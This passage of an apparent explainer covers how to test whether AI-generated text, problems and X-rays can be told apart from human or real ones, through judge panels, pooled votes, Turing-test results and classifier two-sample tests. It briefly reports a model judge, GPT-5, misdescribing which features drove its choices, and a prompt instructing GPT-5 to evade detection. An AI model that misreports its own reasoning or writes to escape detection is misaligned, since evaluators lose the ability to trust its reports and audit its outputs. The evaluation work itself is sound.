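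The team measured that information without relying on any judge by training a simple statistical classifier on 12 features of the answers, including length, punctuation, typing errors and repetition. The classifier picked out the human answer with 98.3 per cent accuracy when the other answer came from GPT-4 and 92.5 per cent when it came from GPT-5. GPT-5's answers were closer to human ones, but the classifier's accuracy fell much less than people's did.

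A panel's knowledge of machine text can go out of date, which seems to be what went wrong here. GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, and judges correctly treated length as a sign of the machine. GPT-5's answers were not noticeably longer, but judges still gave length a lot of weight. They made little use of the features that now mattered most, GPT-5's denser punctuation and lack of typing errors. When asked to find the AI's answer, frequent chatbot users did better and relied on the right features.

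GPT-4 was also strongly biased towards the first answer. When asked to pick the machine's answer, it chose the first one in roughly 87 per cent of trials where that was correct and in 63 per cent of trials where it was wrong. Its negative d′ when asked to pick the human's answer came instead from treating length as a sign of human writing, which made it wrong more often than right.

The study has limits that matter for expert tests. Its judges were members of the public. The study included only answers that showed correct reasoning about the story, so judges could not identify the machine by errors in that reasoning. Much of what the classifier detected was punctuation and typing errors, which are weak evidence of an answer's quality. Because each model judged only its own generation's text, GPT-5's success may be partly due to familiarity with its own style.

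A model judge's explanations also need checking. GPT-5 usually named features it had used, but it misreported which way some of them had influenced its choices. For example, it described detail and readability as signs of AI text, although it was more likely to judge text with those features as human-written. People gave more accurate descriptions of how they had chosen, although they were worse at the task.

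### How pooling can reveal a difference

When judges do only slightly better than guessing, a difference between the model's output and the ground truth may show only in their combined answers. Suppose each student in Golub and colleagues' study of game-theory problems could identify the source 53 per cent of the time. Over 40 problems, a student would average 21.2 correct answers instead of the 20 expected from guessing, but luck typically moves the score by about three. Across all 67 students and 2,680 answers, the expected total is about 1,420 instead of 1,340, and luck typically moves the total by only about 26.

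Golub and colleagues concluded that no single evaluator could distinguish GPT-5's problems from human-written ones, but that the evaluators' pooled answers showed a difference. Individual students were right 30 to 70 per cent of the time, about the spread expected from 67 people guessing at random. To test the pooled answers, the team kept them fixed and shuffled the labels "human" and "GPT-5" among the problems 10,000 times. The answers matched the real labels 50.9 per cent of the time and the shuffled labels 48.8 per cent of the time on average. Fewer than 2 per cent of the shuffles matched the answers as well as the real labels did (p = 0.014).

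The baseline of 48.8 per cent is suspicious, however, because about half of the problems the students saw were human, so guessing should have averaged 50 per cent. The students answered "human" 56 per cent of the time whatever the source, and at that rate shuffled labels give 48.8 per cent if only 40 per cent of the labels are "human". Human problems make up 40 per cent of the collection if versions with and without solutions count separately, but the students saw each human problem more often than each of GPT-5's. Against a baseline of 50 per cent, the overall result is well within chance (p ≈ 0.18).

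The same flaw would explain why the two groups who saw solutions had p-values of 0.105 and 0.488 separately but 0.002 together. Some evidence remains in the answers that students gave with at least moderate confidence after seeing the solutions. These answers were right 53.4 per cent of the time, and combining the two groups' separate p-values for them gives about 0.02.

The classifier's results are stronger evidence that the problems differ. Its accuracy of up to 70 per cent implies a total-variation distance of at least 0.4 between the two sources. The clearest difference was in the ratio of solution length to problem length, which averaged 2.27 for the professors' problems and 1.66 for those GPT-5 wrote with the long prompt. The long prompt told GPT-5 to evade detection, but a short, ordinary prompt produced problems with a ratio closer to the professors' (1.96). Golub and colleagues worry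 that a course built on such problems could drift without anyone noticing, because each problem looks normal by itself.

Pooling can also mean taking a vote on each item. If 101 judges are each right 53 per cent of the time and make independent errors, the majority is right about 73 per cent of the time. But if the judges share a mistaken belief, such as "longer answers come from machines", the majority will be wrong more often than any individual judge.

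In *Eyes Tell the Truth* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), sixteen radiologists looked at 30 real chest X-rays and 30 synthetic ones, which the image generator RoentGen had produced from real patients' reports. Individually, they recognised 74 per cent of the synthetic images and 86 per cent of the real ones. Wong and colleagues state in their abstract that radiologists identified 96.6 per cent of the synthetic images, but that figure comes from a vote among the radiologists. A hospital where one radiologist reads each scan should expect a detection rate closer to 74 per cent.

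A majority vote can also correct for one judge's errors. One of the five frequent users in Russell and colleagues' study detected only 16.7 per cent of articles by a newer model, o1-Pro, and none after the researchers instructed the model to write more like a person. The five judges' majority vote was still wrong on only one of 300 articles across all the experiments. Testers should therefore report both individual accuracy, which reflects ordinary use, and the pooled result, which is better evidence of whether a difference exists.

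### When judges choose the model over a person

Sometimes judges do worse than chance because they prefer the machine. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, had judges exchange messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes and then say which was the person. The judges were 284 students and online workers, who took turns as judge and as the human in the conversation. Some of the models received a persona, which meant instructions to act like an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. The table shows how often judges chose each system over the real person:

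| System | Judges took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

ELIZA was included to check that the judges were paying attention. They usually spotted it, so careless guessing does not explain the result for GPT-4.5. In a later test with 15-minute conversations, judges chose GPT-5 with the same persona 59 per cent of the time.

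Jones and Bergen explain that a model can seem more human than a real person because judges compare each conversation with their own ideas of how people and machines behave, rather than measuring humanlikeness directly. A model can fit a judge's idea of a person better than a real person does. The judges' reasons support this explanation. Some chose ELIZA because it was sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI. Others correctly picked the person because they didn't know something "that any AI should know".

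Jones and Bergen also raise an objection to their own result. If judges choose the model significantly more often than the person, the two are not indistinguishable. This is right in the strict sense of the word, because anyone who knew about the pattern could reverse the judges' answers and identify GPT-4.5 correctly 73 per cent of the time.

Jones and Bergen reply that people differ too. If two humans competed, one might also win most of the time because of their personality or way of writing, so a successful model only has to seem more human than most people do. This is a reasonable defence of a different claim, that GPT-4.5 was as convincing as a person. But the experiment had no games between two humans, so we don't know how many people would win 73 per cent of the time. Jones and Bergen also suggest that the humans might have done equally well if they, like the model, had been told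 to play an introverted 19-year-old.

Experts also have expectations of this kind. Ramos's review includes a study in which 20 university language instructors recognised machine translations from English into Arabic only about 28 per cent of the time. The instructors may have expected the machine's version to be clumsier. In an expert test, a score that low is evidence that the sources really differ, and the judges' reasons can show which expectation misled them.

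Each judge met only one version of GPT-4.5's persona, an introverted young person, and found it believable. Someone who read all 254 of its conversations would presumably have noticed that the human participants varied much more than the persona did, which no single judge could see.

### What single items cannot show

A model can produce outputs that all look real but are too similar to each other, a failure called mode collapse. StyleGAN2's tissue images had this problem.

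A batch of outputs can reveal the repetition. If a model has only 50 different outputs and uses them equally often, a batch of ten will include at least one repeat 62 per cent of the time. A tester can therefore show judges ten outputs from the model beside ten references and ask which set is the model's. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) supports this approach by proving that even a small difference between two sources becomes detectable with enough independent samples from one of them. According to *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026), the number needed grows in proportion to 1/δ², where δ is the total-variation distance, so detecting half the difference takes about four times as many samples.

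Copying is harder to catch. A model that returned real X-rays from its training data would pass any test of realism, and judges could catch it only by recognising a particular patient. Golub and colleagues note that combining the judges' answers would not help, because pure copying leaves no difference between the sources to find. The tester instead has to search the training data for the closest match to each output, and do the same for real items that were not in the training data. If the model's outputs are much closer to the training data than those fresh items are, it is probably copying. In medicine, copying could also expose private patient data.

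A third limitation is that these tests can miss rare but serious errors. Suppose a model writes reports exactly as a radiologist would, except that one in 100 names the wrong lung. The total-variation distance between the model's reports and the radiologist's is at most 0.01, so even the best possible detector, shown one report at a time, would be right at most 50.5 per cent of the time. A test with 100 cases would contain no such error 37 per cent of the time. If one did appear and every judge noticed it, the model's win rate would fall by no more than a percentage point.

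A small test that finds no serious errors is weak evidence of safety. If none of 100 outputs contains a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent (the upper 95 per cent limit). Testers would need about 3,000 outputs without a serious error to lower that limit to 0.1 per cent. They can use their time better by concentrating on cases where a serious error is most likely.

Before Wong and colleagues tested the synthetic X-rays, another radiologist had removed those with significant unrealistic features. The test is therefore a fair measure of screened images, but it reveals little about the generator's worst results. An average can also hide weaknesses. The radiologists recognised as synthetic 75 per cent of the generated images of healthy patients and 88 per cent of those showing fluid around the lungs. With only 30 synthetic images, the difference may be noise, but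 if it is real, the generator was less convincing where a diagnosis matters most.

### Adding a trained classifier

A classifier can help to separate the two causes of a chance result. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) sets out a standard method, which works as follows:

1. Collect equal numbers of model outputs and references, and label each with its source.
2. Shuffle them and divide them into a training set and a test set. Keep all the items from one patient in the same set.
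3. Train a classifier on the training set to predict the source.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
5. Compare the accuracy with 50 per cent, the level expected if the sources are the same.

The tester can then read the two results together:

| | Classifier at chance | Classifier above chance |
|---|---|---|
| **Judges at chance** | Neither found a difference, though one may exist | The sources differ and the judges missed it |
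| **Judges above chance** | The sources differ, but the classifier lacks the right features or enough data | The sources differ and both detect it |

In *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?*, You, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used classifiers to tell real images from lifelike ones made by several generators. Most of the classifiers were more than 98 per cent accurate. As a control, the team used the same types of classifier to separate two sets of images from one generator, and accuracy fell to between 50 and 51 per cent. This control is worth copying because it shows that the high scores don't come from a fault in the procedure.

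A score near 50 per cent applies only to the classifier used, as *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) explains, just as a chance result from people applies only to the people tested. A classifier with a different design or more training data might do better. In You and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose with the number of training images and passed 99.5 per cent with 50,000 from each source. An expert test with 100 cases is far too small to train such a system, but the model can usually produce more outputs, and simple features may be enough, as in Golub and colleagues' classifier, which needed only nine features and 180 problems.

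A classifier's high score doesn't mean that the difference it found matters. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), a simple classifier given only features of writing style recognised AI text more than 90 per cent of the time in most settings. A radiology report can have a distinctive style and still be accurate. The tester should find out which features the classifier relies on, then retrain it without those that don't matter for the task.

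Classifiers are also poor at finding rare errors, for the reason given above. *Systematic Evaluation of Generative Machine Learning Capability to Simulate Distributions of Observables* (2023) describes a model that simulates particle collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. A classifier could barely distinguish the model's output from that of a conventional simulation, but the match was worst for extreme values, which are rare and may be the ones that matter to a physicist looking for unusual events.

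### Comparing distributions and testing in use

Variety is easier to measure across a whole collection of outputs. The tester can compare how often each diagnosis appears in the model's reports and in real ones, or how much tumour size and image texture vary in each set. The tester can also measure how similar the outputs are to each other. If random pairs of synthetic scans are much more alike than random pairs of real scans, the model's outputs lack variety.

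A single summary score is not enough to show how closely two sets of images match. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), commonly used to score image generators, compares the averages and spread of features that a neural network extracts from real and generated images. Lower scores are better, and the generators that You and colleagues tested scored very well, yet classifiers still recognised their images easily. Differences in FID also did not match how easily classifiers could tell generators apart. Classifiers struggled to separate images from the smallest and largest versions of one generator, whose scores clearly differed (2.91 and 1.81), but easily separated images from unrelated generators with similar scores.

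The most direct way to find out whether a difference matters is to use the outputs for their intended purpose. If synthetic images are meant for training other software, the tester can train one version on real images and another on synthetic ones, then test both on new real images. A study by You and colleagues found that replacing real images with generated ones made classifiers worse at recognising objects, while adding generated images to the real ones improved them. They also suggest that image generators deteriorate when each generation trains on the last one's output because a mismatch too small to see in any single picture builds up.

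When a model's outputs are meant for doctors, testers can measure the decisions doctors make from them. In the X-ray study, the radiologists diagnosed every image about ten days before they learned that some were synthetic. Their findings agreed with the original reports for 55 per cent of the real images and 59 per cent of the synthetic ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). The synthetic images therefore seem to have shown the reported diseases about as well as the real ones, even though a panel could recognise nearly all of them as fake. But the radiologists missed or disagreed with so many of the original findings, even on real images, that this measure could easily hide a moderate loss of quality. A test with confirmed diagnoses and more images would be more sensitive, and testers could also count the mistakes that would have changed a patient's treatment.
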